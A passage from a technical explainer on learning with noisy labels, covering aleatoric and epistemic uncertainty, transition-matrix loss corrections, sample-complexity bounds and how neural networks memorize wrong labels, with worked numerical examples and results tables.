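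Repeated labeling removes randomness in the annotators' choices, but it can't recover information lost to blur if the annotators see the same blurred image as the model. Suppose 60% of the photographs that look like this one show a dog and the rest show cats, and each annotator guesses "dog" with probability 0.6, whatever the photograph shows. The majority of nine annotators is "dog" 73% of the time, and the majority of 99 about 98% of the time. With enough annotators, the recorded label becomes almost perfectly predictable, but it is still wrong for the 40% of photographs that show cats, and the uncertainty about the true class stays at 0.67 nats.

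An annotator who labels every poodle "cat" makes errors that aren't random. If they label the whole dataset, a model that recognizes poodles can predict their labels with certainty, and more data makes it more confident in the wrong class. If five annotators divide the photographs at random and only one mislabels poodles this way, a poodle is labelled "cat" with probability 0.2, and the lowest achievable expected log loss on poodles is 0.50 nats. That uncertainty disappears if the input includes the annotator's name, or if all five label every photograph and the majority label is used. It remains if the same person labels each poodle three times.

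*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns against equating systematic errors with epistemic uncertainty, and the poodle case supports that warning. The annotator's habit is entirely systematic, yet it produces aleatoric uncertainty for a model whose inputs don't include who labeled each example.

Labels can also follow a rule that is too complex for the model. Suppose a program labels a photograph "dog" if a checksum of its pixel values is even and "cat" if it is odd. The photograph fully determines the label, but a model that cannot learn the checksum can do no better than guess, which leaves a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 nats (ln 2) per label. Researchers disagree on what to call this remaining uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible within the chosen modeling framework, so by its definition all of the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.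 It also notes that a richer model could turn such apparent noise into structure.

The other definition that *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes counts only the randomness left at each input as aleatoric. The checksum leaves none, so all 0.69 nats are epistemic. The advantage of this definition is that a weak model's failings don't count as a property of the data. In practice, though, a model's failure to find a hidden rule doesn't prove that there isn't one. Even the "random" flips in noise experiments usually come from a program that would produce the same flips again from the same seed.

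Finally, competent people can disagree about the classes themselves. Gala's examples are the boundary between sidewalk and road, tumor grading, hatefulness ratings, and ImageNet's separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When both answers are defensible, there may be no single true class, and then a flip rate has no clear meaning. Stricter guidelines can force agreement, but *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which Gala quotes, argues that this does not improve quality, because annotators have to make choices they may not consider valid.

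It works better here to have the model predict the share of annotators who would choose each class, which makes disagreement part of the answer rather than noise. Uncertainty about that share is epistemic, and more annotators reduce it. If annotators are evenly split between two classes on an image, 50 votes estimate the share with a standard error of about seven percentage points.

### Mistakes and ambiguity in CIFAR-10H

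CIFAR-10H has enough votes to attempt this. Peterson and colleagues created it for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019) by collecting about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The vote shares can serve as "soft labels", which replace an image's single class with a distribution over classes. Gala recommends training on soft labels as an easy and strong baseline.

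Many votes per image make it possible to tell careless slips from real ambiguity, because slips scatter over all images while ambiguity is concentrated in some. Suppose two hypothetical datasets each have two classes and 10,000 images with 50 votes per image, and 5% of the votes in each go against the majority. In the first, every annotator has a 5% chance of slipping on any image. In the second, the votes are unanimous on 90% of the images and evenly split on the rest. The average entropy is 0.20 nats per image in the first dataset and 0.07 in the second. Only one or two images in the first dataset would have ten or more dissenting votes, whereas 1,000 images in the second would have about 25 each.

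The votes can also show whether an original label was a mistake. If the dataset labels an image "cat" and 48 of 50 people choose "dog", the original label is almost certainly wrong. If "dog" wins by 26 to 24, the image is ambiguous and "cat" was a reasonable answer. Guo's count of wrong labels includes both cases because it goes by the most common vote.

Annotators' votes are limited evidence. Even a unanimous vote may be a shared mistake. A split vote on a 32 by 32 pixel picture shows that people can't identify the object at that size, but they might be able to identify it in a larger original. Annotators' stated confidence isn't reliable either. Gala describes a study in which more than 100 people marked objects in murky underwater images. Their stated confidence was noisy and depended heavily on what they already knew.

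### Who decides what is irreducible

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same label noise could then be epistemic for a team that can afford more annotators and aleatory for one that can't.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree with the two engineers that the terms depend on context, but they tie the context to a formal setting made up of the possible inputs and outputs, the models under consideration and the probability distribution of the data. Within that setting, the floor is a fact that a modeler can be wrong about. If a team trains on the agency's photographs and never thinks of the logo, it foresees no way to get below 0.50 nats, so that uncertainty is aleatory under the engineering definition. Under the formal definition, the true floor is 0.39 nats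 because the logo is in the picture. The formal definition is more useful for testing uncertainty estimates, since it provides a true value to check them against.

Bickford Smith and colleagues object that two terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", are too few for the quantities researchers want to measure. "Epistemic uncertainty" can stand for the entropy of the model's parameters, for the mutual information in the entropy decomposition, or for the drop in predictive entropy after unlimited new data. They propose starting from the decision at hand. Its loss function determines how to measure uncertainty, with entropy used for log loss and variance for squared error. The loss function, the learning method and the policy for acquiring data together determine how much of the uncertainty is reducible.

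Because nobody has unlimited data, they consider it more useful to estimate how much a limited number of new examples would reduce uncertainty. That can be much less than the reduction from unlimited data. In the dog example, after eight "dog" labels out of ten, the epistemic term is 0.039 nats, but the next label will lower the total uncertainty by only about 0.003 nats on average.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. The construction can be restated as a labeling problem. Suppose an agency records its labels as 0 and 1, and nobody knows which means "dog". Both codings are equally likely, the agency makes no mistakes, and the training set comes entirely from other sources. The label of a clear dog photograph from this agency is then uncertain by 0.69 nats. All of this uncertainty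 is epistemic by the mutual-information measure, because anyone who knew the coding would have none. More data from the other sources will not reduce it, but a single labeled photograph from the agency would remove it.

Young therefore distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty from two kinds of epistemic uncertainty, one that more data from the same source can reduce and one that requires a different source. The boundary between the two epistemic kinds is gradual. If the agency's flip rate is 0.2, then 0.19 of the 0.69 nats are epistemic. If one training example in 10,000 comes from the agency, then by Young's bound at least a quarter of the 0.19 nats remains after training on 10,000 examples. If all the examples came from the agency, twenty would be enough to reduce the epistemic part to about 0.01 nats or less.

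A more radical view is that all such uncertainty is ignorance, with quantum measurements as the only possible exception. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a deliberately provocative forum post, argues that Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle, could predict every coin toss and all sensor noise. Commenters replied that no physical observer could measure precisely enough to predict a gas for even a second, and that chaotic systems amplify quantum randomness to everyday scales.

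If the photograph contains no trace of what caused the label errors, the entropy of the label given the photograph is 0.50 nats whether or not the world is deterministic. This holds even though label errors seem to favor the radical view, since they have causes, such as a slip of the mouse or a misread instruction.

### What to collect next

Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, writes that "uncertainty is uncertainty" at a very basic level. He grants that the distinctions between kinds of uncertainty reflect practical issues, such as what information to gather, but would prefer to address those issues directly. Keeping the two kinds apart can also take a lot of work. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, handling uncertainty would take up much, if not most, of the work under one committee's rules for assessing earthquake hazards.

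The main reply is that total uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which data to collect. A model may have 0.69 nats of uncertainty about a photograph from a source that labels by coin toss, and as much about a dog breed absent from its training data. Another label from the first source would not reduce the model's uncertainty, while a label for the new breed could reduce it a good deal. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the distinction because it makes clear which uncertainties one could reduce.

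Experiments in active learning, where the model helps choose which examples to label next, support this. Bickford Smith and colleagues compared choosing by total predictive entropy with choosing by the mutual-information term, a method known as BALD. BALD led to better models, although its score tended to be the worse estimate of how far uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that BALD works because it approximates how much information the next label will give about the parameters, and active learning usually looks only a few labels ahead. Young adds that such information can be useless for the prediction at hand. His rule subtracts the information that the new label would still give about the parameters if the label to be predicted were already known.

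A high aleatoric estimate, by contrast, is a reason not to buy more of the same data, but it doesn't show a team what to buy instead, whereas a small audit can. The team could give several annotators both the copies the model uses and the sharp originals of a few hundred photographs, and have an expert check a sample of the answers. If the annotators agree on the originals but not on the copies, better images will help. If they disagree on the originals and the expert can resolve the disagreements, the money should go to better labels. If experts disagree as well, the team should redefine the classes or have the model predict the distribution of labels. The expert needs to check some cases where the annotators agree too, because no other part of the audit would reveal a mistake they all made.

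## When more data recovers the true classes despite the noise

With more data, a classifier can learn to identify the true class of every clear photograph, because it only has to learn which label is most probable. The next noisy label remains uncertain no matter how much data is added.

Suppose a classifier for two classes is right about the true class with probability a, and the flips have nothing to do with its mistakes. It agrees with a noisy test label when both are right or both are wrong:

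agreement = a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) · a

At a flip rate of 0.2, a classifier that is right about every photograph scores 80% against the noisy labels, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. Anyone who knows the flip rate can calculate the classifier's true accuracy from its score. For example, a classifier that scores 77% identifies the true class 95% of the time.

### Which noise preserves the most probable class

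Under symmetric noise with flip rate ρ, the noisy probability of class k is (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) · pₖ plus a constant, where pₖ is the clean probability and K is the number of classes. The factor in front of pₖ is positive when ρ is below (K − 1)/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. The class with the highest clean probability then also has the highest noisy probability. With ten classes and a flip rate of 0.8, a clear photograph of a dog has the label "dog" with probability 0.2 and each other label with probability 0.089, so "dog" is still the most likely label.

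Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, confirmed these thresholds in simulations. They trained a small network on images of the ten handwritten digits and gradually raised the flip rate. Accuracy on the true classes held up until the rate approached 0.9, then collapsed. In a two-class problem, it collapsed at 0.5.

Class-dependent noise is less forgiving. Under Gala's matrix, where 40% of docks but no rocks are mislabeled, a clear picture of a dock is safe, because "dock" still has probability 0.6. But a blurred picture with a 70% chance of showing a dock carries the label "dock" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so a classifier that has learned everything about these labels will answer "rock". It answers "dock" only when the chance of a dock exceeds 0.5/0.6, or 83%. For two classes with flip rates ρ₊ and ρ₋, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in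 *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that the threshold on the clean probability of the first class moves from 1/2 to

(1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Zhu and colleagues prove exactly which label noise leaves the most probable class unchanged. If each input's true class is certain, noise has this property whenever each row of the transition matrix has its largest entry on the diagonal, even if the matrix varies from input to input. If inputs may be ambiguous to any degree, only symmetric noise is guaranteed to have it, though the flip rate may still vary. This is because when two classes are nearly tied, any noise that favors the less likely one can make it the most probable label.

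### The price in data

Noise shrinks the lead of the most probable label, so a learner needs more examples to detect that lead. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many examples are enough for a learner that chooses among N candidate rules, one of which always gives the true class. Without noise, the learner can discard a rule at its first mistake. This no longer works when labels are noisy, because even the right rule fails to match a share ρ of them, so the learner picks the rule with the fewest mismatches. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of the inputs has a mismatch rate of ρ + ε(1 − 2ρ), which is only ε(1 − 2ρ) higher than the right rule's rate.

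Detecting a difference s between two rates takes a number of examples proportional to 1/s². By Angluin and Laird's argument, the chosen rule has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m = 2/(ε²(1 − 2ρ)²) · ln(2N/δ)

examples. The flip rate enters through the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)². A learner that doesn't know ρ exactly can put an upper bound on it into the formula.

The same factor governs a much simpler learner, which takes the majority label among n nearly identical clear photographs. The last column of the table shows how large n must be for that majority to be right 99% of the time.

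| Flip rate | Lead over a rule with 5% error | 1/(1 − 2ρ)² | Labels for a 99% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 points | 1.6 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 3 points | 2.8 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 2 points | 6.3 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 1 point | 25 | about 130 |
| 0.45 | 0.5 points | 100 | about 540 |

Moderate noise is therefore cheap, but each halving of the distance to 0.5 quadruples the cost.

Angluin and Laird's formula overstates how quickly the number of examples needed grows as ε shrinks. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* lowers the requirement to the order of d/(ε(1 − 2ρ)²), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of rules is. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on the flip rate ρ is unavoidable.

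The learner can also find an upper bound on the flip rate from the noisy labels. On average, the correct rule disagrees with the labels at rate ρ, and every other rule disagrees at least as often, so the lowest disagreement rate in a sample is an estimate of ρ. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with a bound of 1/4, then tries 3/8, 7/16 and so on, drawing a larger sample each time. It stops once the lowest observed rate is clearly below the current bound.

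Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete, even when each rule only requires some subset of yes-or-no features to be present. Practical methods therefore minimize smoother losses, which don't always have the same guarantee.

Theorists are still refining the rates at which error falls with more data. In many datasets the labels are noisiest near the boundary between classes. Tsybakov's noise condition describes this pattern with a number α, which is larger when fewer inputs have nearly tied labels. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) gives an algorithm whose excess error, meaning its error above the best possible, shrinks like (d/n)^(1/(2−α)) after n examples. This closes a logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds that had been open for decades. As α goes from 0 to 1, the rate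 improves from √(d/n) to d/n. For deep networks, *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the excess error by a statistical part and an approximation part, which reflects the limits of the network, and extends the bounds to examples that depend on one another.

### Correcting the loss

If the flip rates are known, the threshold shift caused by class-dependent noise is easy to correct. Natarajan and colleagues prove that the right threshold on the probability of the noisy label is (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. For docks and rocks this is 0.3, so the classifier should predict "dock" whenever the label "dock" has a probability above 0.3. Training can build in this threshold by weighting missed "dock" labels by 0.7 and missed "rock" labels by 0.3.

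Their other method changes the loss so that the noise cancels on average. Let ℓ(q, y) be the loss of prediction q when the label is y, let y′ be the other class, and let ρ(y) be the flip rate of class y. The corrected loss is

ℓ̃(q, y) = [(1 − ρ(y′)) · ℓ(q, y) − ρ(y) · ℓ(q, y′)] / (1 − ρ(y) − ρ(y′))

Averaged over the random flips, it equals the ordinary loss on the true class.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extend the idea to any number of classes. Their backward correction collects the losses for all possible labels in a vector ℓ and multiplies it by the inverse of the transition matrix:

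ℓ← = T⁻¹ℓ

With two classes this is the formula of Natarajan and colleagues. The forward correction leaves the loss alone and adds noise to the prediction instead:

ℓ→(p̂) = ℓ(Tᵀp̂)

Here the network outputs probabilities p̂ for the true classes. Multiplying p̂ by Tᵀ gives probabilities for the noisy labels, which the loss compares with the observed label. After training, the prediction is p̂ itself, without the multiplication.

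Take a clear photograph of a dog, two classes, a flip rate of 0.2, and a network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. The log losses, in nats, are:

| Loss | Label "dog" (80% of cases) | Label "cat" (20%) | Average | Prediction with the lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.545 | 0.8 |
| Backward | −0.627 | 3.035 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Forward | 0.301 | 1.347 | 0.510 | 1 |

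The average backward loss of 0.105 equals the loss the network would have on the true class. The forward loss is the log loss of the noisy prediction, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Its average can't be lower than 0.50 nats, the entropy of the noisy label, and it reaches that minimum when the network is certain of "dog". The forward-corrected model still includes the uncertainty about the label, but in T rather than in the prediction of the true class.

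The backward guarantee is stronger in theory because it holds for every possible prediction, while the forward guarantee covers only the minimum, and only for a network flexible enough to represent the clean probabilities. In practice, as the negative entry in the table shows, the backward loss can fall below zero. For an example labeled "dog", it falls without limit as the network's predicted probability of "dog" approaches 1, so a network that memorizes its labels can push its training loss toward minus infinity. The forward loss also invites overfitting. *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) counters this by bounding the training loss from below, on the grounds that noise sets a minimum for the average loss.

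Both corrections still require more data as noise increases. The error bound of Natarajan and colleagues contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Under symmetric noise, the number of examples must therefore again grow as 1/(1 − 2ρ)² to keep the bound the same.

Patrini and colleagues tested the corrections on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of injected noise. The first was symmetric, with a flip rate of 0.2. The second changed 60% of the labels in five classes to a similar class: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse, and cat and dog to each other. The table gives the accuracy of a 32-layer network on clean test images.

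| Training loss | No noise | Symmetric, 20% | Similar classes, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 90.1% | 86.6% | 53.6% |
| Backward, T known | 90.1% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Forward, T known | 91.2% | 87.7% | 87.6% |
| Forward, T estimated | 90.5% | 87.9% | 77.6% |

Patrini and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of about a point mean little. Under symmetric noise the forward correction hardly matters, as the theory predicts. In the last column, the wrong label outnumbers the right one in five of the ten classes, so the most probable label is wrong for half the images. The uncorrected network is right about half the time there, while the forward correction with the true T recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. They suspect that the backward correction does worse because of the matrix inversion or because the changed loss is harder to optimize.

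### Where the transition matrix comes from

Noisy labels alone don't determine T. If 80% of similar-looking photographs are labeled "dog", they may all show dogs, with a fifth of the labels flipped. Or the labels may all be correct, with a fifth of the photographs showing cats. Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of it can't distinguish them.

To separate them, Patrini and colleagues assume that each class has "perfect examples", inputs that belong to it with certainty. For a perfect example of class i, the label probabilities are row i of T. They first train a network on the noisy labels without any correction. For each class i, they find the input for which the network's predicted probability of label i is highest, and use the predicted probabilities of all the labels for that input as row i. They then train again with the corrected loss. Estimating T this way also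 requires the first network to predict the noisy labels accurately.

If even the clearest photograph of a dog has only a 90% chance of showing a dog, the label "dog" has a probability of at most 0.74 when the flip rate is 0.2. The procedure then overestimates the flip rate as 0.26, and the corrected network becomes certain about somewhat ambiguous photographs.

A worse failure occurs when most labels of a class are wrong. In the CIFAR-10 test, 60% of cats were labeled "dog" and 60% of dogs were labeled "cat", so the images with the highest probability of "dog" were cats. The procedure would then treat these cats as perfect examples of dogs and swap the two classes, which may explain most of the gap between 87.6% and 77.6%. Having many classes also makes estimation harder. On CIFAR-100, with 60% of the labels moved to a similar class, the forward correction reached 68.4% with the true T but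 15.9% with the estimated one, slightly less than the uncorrected network's 17.1%.

The alternative is to check some labels by hand. Clothing1M contains a million clothing images with noisy labels. Patrini and colleagues computed T from 50,000 images in a separate part of the set that has both noisy and clean labels. On this real noise, the forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%. Further training on the 50,000 clean labels raised it to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network trained on the clean labels alone. The noisy labels were therefore useful, but the clean labels raised accuracy more when used for training than when used to estimate T.

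An estimate of T is also useful when a classifier is already accurate. Developers often calibrate a trained network, which means adjusting its confidence to match its accuracy on held-out examples. If a fifth of the held-out labels are wrong, a network that is always right appears to be only 80% accurate, so calibration sets its confidence to 80%. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, finds that label noise harms calibration more than training, and uses an estimated noise model to reconstruct the confidence that clean labels would have produced.

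### Nearest neighbors and linear models

Even under symmetric noise, more data helps only if the learning method makes use of it. A k-nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new input the majority label of the k most similar training examples. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, prove that with two classes and symmetric noise, its error on true classes approaches the best possible, at the same rate as without noise. This requires k to grow with the dataset, but more slowly than the dataset itself. The noise adds a term to their error bound:

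2ρ/((1 − 2ρ)√k)

Keeping this term constant while the flip rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 takes 36 times as many neighbors.

With k = 1, the classifier is the memorizer described earlier. On clear photographs, its error on true classes approaches the flip rate rather than zero as the dataset grows.

Under asymmetric noise, k-nearest neighbors classifies most inputs correctly but fails on those that Gao and colleagues call "totally misled", whose most probable label is not their most probable class. In the example of docks and rocks, these are the pictures with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 of being labeled "dock". Gao and colleagues estimate both flip rates and reverse the vote in that interval, which is equivalent to using the earlier threshold of 0.3. If the flip rates are known, the corrected method again approaches the lowest possible error.

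A well-known negative result concerns boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote. Most boosting methods choose the weights by minimizing a convex loss, such as the log loss. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that for a broad class of such losses and any flip rate above zero, there is a dataset that the method classifies perfectly when trained on clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on noisy ones. More data doesn't help, because the proof assumes the booster has the exact distribution of the noisy labels. Stopping training early doesn't help either.

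Their dataset has only four examples, all of the same class, each described by two measurements. One lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number. The first measurement is always positive, so a classifier that uses it alone can label all four correctly. But when a linear model is fitted with the log loss, with γ = 0.01 and a flip rate of 0.2, the weight on the first measurement stays near 1.4. A large weight would make the model nearly certain about the example at (1, 0) and produce a large loss whenever that label is flipped. A weight of 1.4 has little effect on the three examples close to zero, so their predictions depend mainly on the second measurement. The example at (γ, 5γ) has more influence on the second weight than the other two combined. The best value for that weight is about 13.7, which gives the two examples at (γ, −γ) a probability of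 only 0.47 for their true class.

A model free to choose a probability for each example would give all four 0.8 and classify them all correctly. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) therefore blame the linear model, not the convex loss, in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*. Long and Servedio likewise explain that their theorem doesn't contradict earlier proofs that boosting finds the best classifier in the long run, because those proofs assume a sufficiently rich model. The linear model can represent the true classes in this dataset but not the probabilities of the noisy labels, which training with the log loss requires. The backward correction would also solve the problem given unlimited data, because its average equals the clean loss for every model, including linear ones.

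### When ignoring the noise is close to optimal

Zhu and colleagues ask how well any method can do if it has only noisy labels and knows nothing about how the flips arise. They measure how much of the lead of the most probable class survives in the labels, and call this the relative signal strength:

M(x) = minⱼ (max p̃ − p̃ⱼ)/(max p − pⱼ)

As before, p and p̃ are the clean and noisy class probabilities for the input x. The minimum runs over the classes j, excluding any that tie for the highest probability in both p and p̃. If the true class is certain and the noisy probabilities of the three labels are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with the true class first, the signal strength is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0), or 0.3. If the most probable noisy label is wrong, the signal strength is zero.

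Symmetric noise gives a signal strength of 1 − 2ρ everywhere with two classes, and 1 − ρK/(K − 1) with K classes. At a flip rate of 0.3, this is 0.4 for two classes but 0.67 for ten, because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes and each is far less common than the correct one.

Let ε now be the share of inputs whose signal strength is no more than some value κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that for every learning method there is a problem of this kind on which its expected error on true classes exceeds the best possible by at least

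(K − 1)/K · ε + a term of order 1/(κ√n)

Only the second term shrinks with more data. When κ = 1 − 2ρ, it implies the familiar 1/(1 − 2ρ)² increase in the number of examples needed. The simplest method picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels and makes no allowance for noise. Its excess error is at most ε plus a term of order √(V/n)/κ, up to logarithmic factors, where V measures the flexibility of the classifier. With ten classes and ε = 4%, the parts of the two bounds that don't shrink with more data are 3.6% and 4%, so in the worst case no method can do much better than one that ignores the noise.

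The theorem is consistent with the success of loss correction in the CIFAR-10 test, because it covers methods that use no information about the noise, while the corrected networks were given the true T. It is also not a reason to train a large network on noisy labels in the ordinary way. Zhu and colleagues found that such a network overfits and loses accuracy as the flip rate rises.

To avoid the overfitting, they propose using a network trained without the noisy labels to turn each image into a list of features, then fitting a linear classifier to these features and the noisy labels, with no correction for the noise. They tested this on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR datasets with labels from human annotators, using features from DINOv2, a network that had learned from images without labels. On CIFAR-100N, the linear classifier reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8%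 for the best specialized method on the public leaderboard. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of the labels are wrong, it reached 95.7%, slightly below the leading method's 96.3%.

Much of this success comes from DINOv2, since the quality of the features determines the overall accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues note. But once the features are fixed, the noise matters little. They estimate that the most probable label is wrong for at most 4% of the images in the noisiest version, so for most of the human mistakes, more data can let the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

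### Flips that change the most probable class

If the noise varies between inputs, an average flip rate below one half does not guarantee that more data will recover the true classes. In an example from Angluin and Laird, adapted here to photographs, every picture shows a dog. One kind of picture, a tenth of the total, has a flip rate of 0.6, and the rest have a flip rate of 0.48, so the average is 0.492. The correct rule, which calls every picture a dog, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls the first kind cats disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that minimizes disagreements will therefore choose the wrong rule, and more data will make that outcome more certain.

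The agency photographs from earlier, a fifth of the total with a flip rate of 0.6 against 0.1 for the rest, show how a better description of the input can turn harmless noise into harmful noise. Suppose all the pictures are clear and the dataset is very large:

| | Agreement with noisy labels | Accuracy on true classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that can't see the logo | 80% | 100% |
| Classifier that uses the logo | 84% | 80% |

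The formula from the start of this section converts the score of 84% to an accuracy of 107%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the flips are not independent of the classifier's mistakes.

A single transition matrix can't correct this, because the average noise is symmetric with a flip rate of 0.2, and adjusting for it doesn't change the classification threshold. A separate matrix for the agency would work, since labels with a known flip rate of 0.6 are as informative as labels with a rate of 0.4. But the method of perfect examples would give an estimate of 0.4, because the agency pictures most often labeled "dog" show cats. Finding the correct rate therefore requires someone to check the true classes of a few agency photographs.

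The same reasoning applies to deliberate tampering. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) considers an adversary who gets a chance to change each label with probability ρ < 1/2 and may decline to use it. This adversary is no harder to learn against than random flips, because each photograph is still more likely than not to keep its correct label. An adversary who can replace the photograph as well as the label can concentrate the damage on a few kinds of input. No method can then guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε), so 4.8% noise rules out guaranteeing an error below 5%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the same limit for several adversarial models, in which the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the error any learning algorithm can achieve.

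## How neural networks fit wrong labels, and the training methods built on it

A large neural network trained for long enough reproduces almost every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Earlier in training, it usually passes through a stage in which it recognizes the true classes well but has not yet learned the individual wrong labels. Most training methods for noisy labels try to preserve what the network has learned by that stage.

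### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration that neural networks can fit wrong labels. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks without changing the settings. A network with about 1.6 million weights matched all 50,000 random labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, no better than guessing, while the same network trained on the true labels reached 86%. On ImageNet, a network matched 95% of more than a million random labels spread over 1,000 classes. Training on random labels took only slightly longer than training on real ones. The networks could also fit random labels when the images were pure noise.

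This was a problem for the learning theory of the time, which explained success on new data by limits on what a model could fit. Rademacher complexity, one measure of those limits, is how well a family of models can match random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so it gives no useful guarantee about performance on new data. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labeling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, that is about 103,000 weights.

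The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the experiment only that a network's architecture isn't enough to explain why it can still do well on new data, and that an explanation must also use properties of the data or the training algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless.

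### Common patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that networks learn real and random data differently. They trained a small network for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Enlarging the dataset also increased the time needed to fit noise far more than the time needed to fit real data, because each new noisy example must be memorized. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before memorizing exceptions.

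A small linear model shows how this order can arise. Suppose 100 clear photographs of dogs carry the label +1 for "dog" or −1 for "cat", with a flip rate of 0.2. The model's output for photograph i is w + vᵢ, where w is a weight shared by all photographs and vᵢ is a private weight for that photograph. All weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error in small steps. At training time t, the output is

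fᵢ(t) = 0.6 · (1 − e^(−101t)) + (yᵢ − 0.6) · (1 − e^(−t))

where yᵢ is the label and 0.6 is the average of all the labels. Every photograph helps to adjust w, so the model learns the average 101 times as fast as it learns each photograph's deviation from it. By t = 0.05 the first term is nearly complete, and the model calls every photograph a dog. The output for a mislabeled photograph turns negative only at t = 0.47, and after that the model reproduces the wrong labels too.

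A new photograph has no private weight, so the model's output for it is w. This value settles at 0.59 and stays there while the model memorizes the wrong labels, so memorization does not harm this model's predictions for new photographs. A real network has no weights reserved for single photographs, and fitting a wrong label also changes its predictions for similar images.

Later work has described the same order in more realistic models. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), deep linear networks first learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs and fit the noise late in training. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that networks memorize mainly in their last few layers, while earlier layers keep features that label noise hardly affects. That would explain why a network trained on wrong labels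 can still provide useful features.

### How memorization hides label noise

A network that has memorized its training labels may give each one a probability of 0.999. The entropy of such a prediction is 0.008 nats, compared with 0.50 nats in the two-class example. The network's predictions on its training set therefore reflect almost none of the aleatoric uncertainty, and they are as confident for the wrong labels as for the right ones.

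An ensemble doesn't necessarily solve this. If ten networks have memorized the same labels, they agree on the training photographs, and both terms of the entropy decomposition are close to zero. On a new photograph, they may be equally confident but disagree, because each has memorized the labels differently. If eight predict "dog" and two predict "cat", the total uncertainty is 0.50 nats, which happens to be correct. But the decomposition counts all of it as epistemic, as if more data of the same kind could remove it.

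The methods below differ in how they reduce memorization and in whether the network's probabilities describe the next noisy label or the true class. The second difference matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to estimate uncertainty.

### Losses that limit the pull of wrong labels

The log loss, −ln p, grows without limit as the probability p of the observed label approaches zero. A confidently recognized dog with the label "cat" therefore has a large influence on training. The mean absolute error, which for a single label is proportional to 1 − p, has a maximum. Generalized cross-entropy lies between the two:

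ℓ(p) = (1 − p^q)/q

It approaches the log loss as q approaches 0 and equals 1 − p when q is 1. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the logit of the observed label, first when the network gives no label a clear lead and then when it assigns the observed label a very low probability. The last column gives the probability of "dog" that minimizes the average loss on clear dog photographs with a flip rate of 0.2.

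| Loss | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.01 | Best prediction for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 1 − p | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

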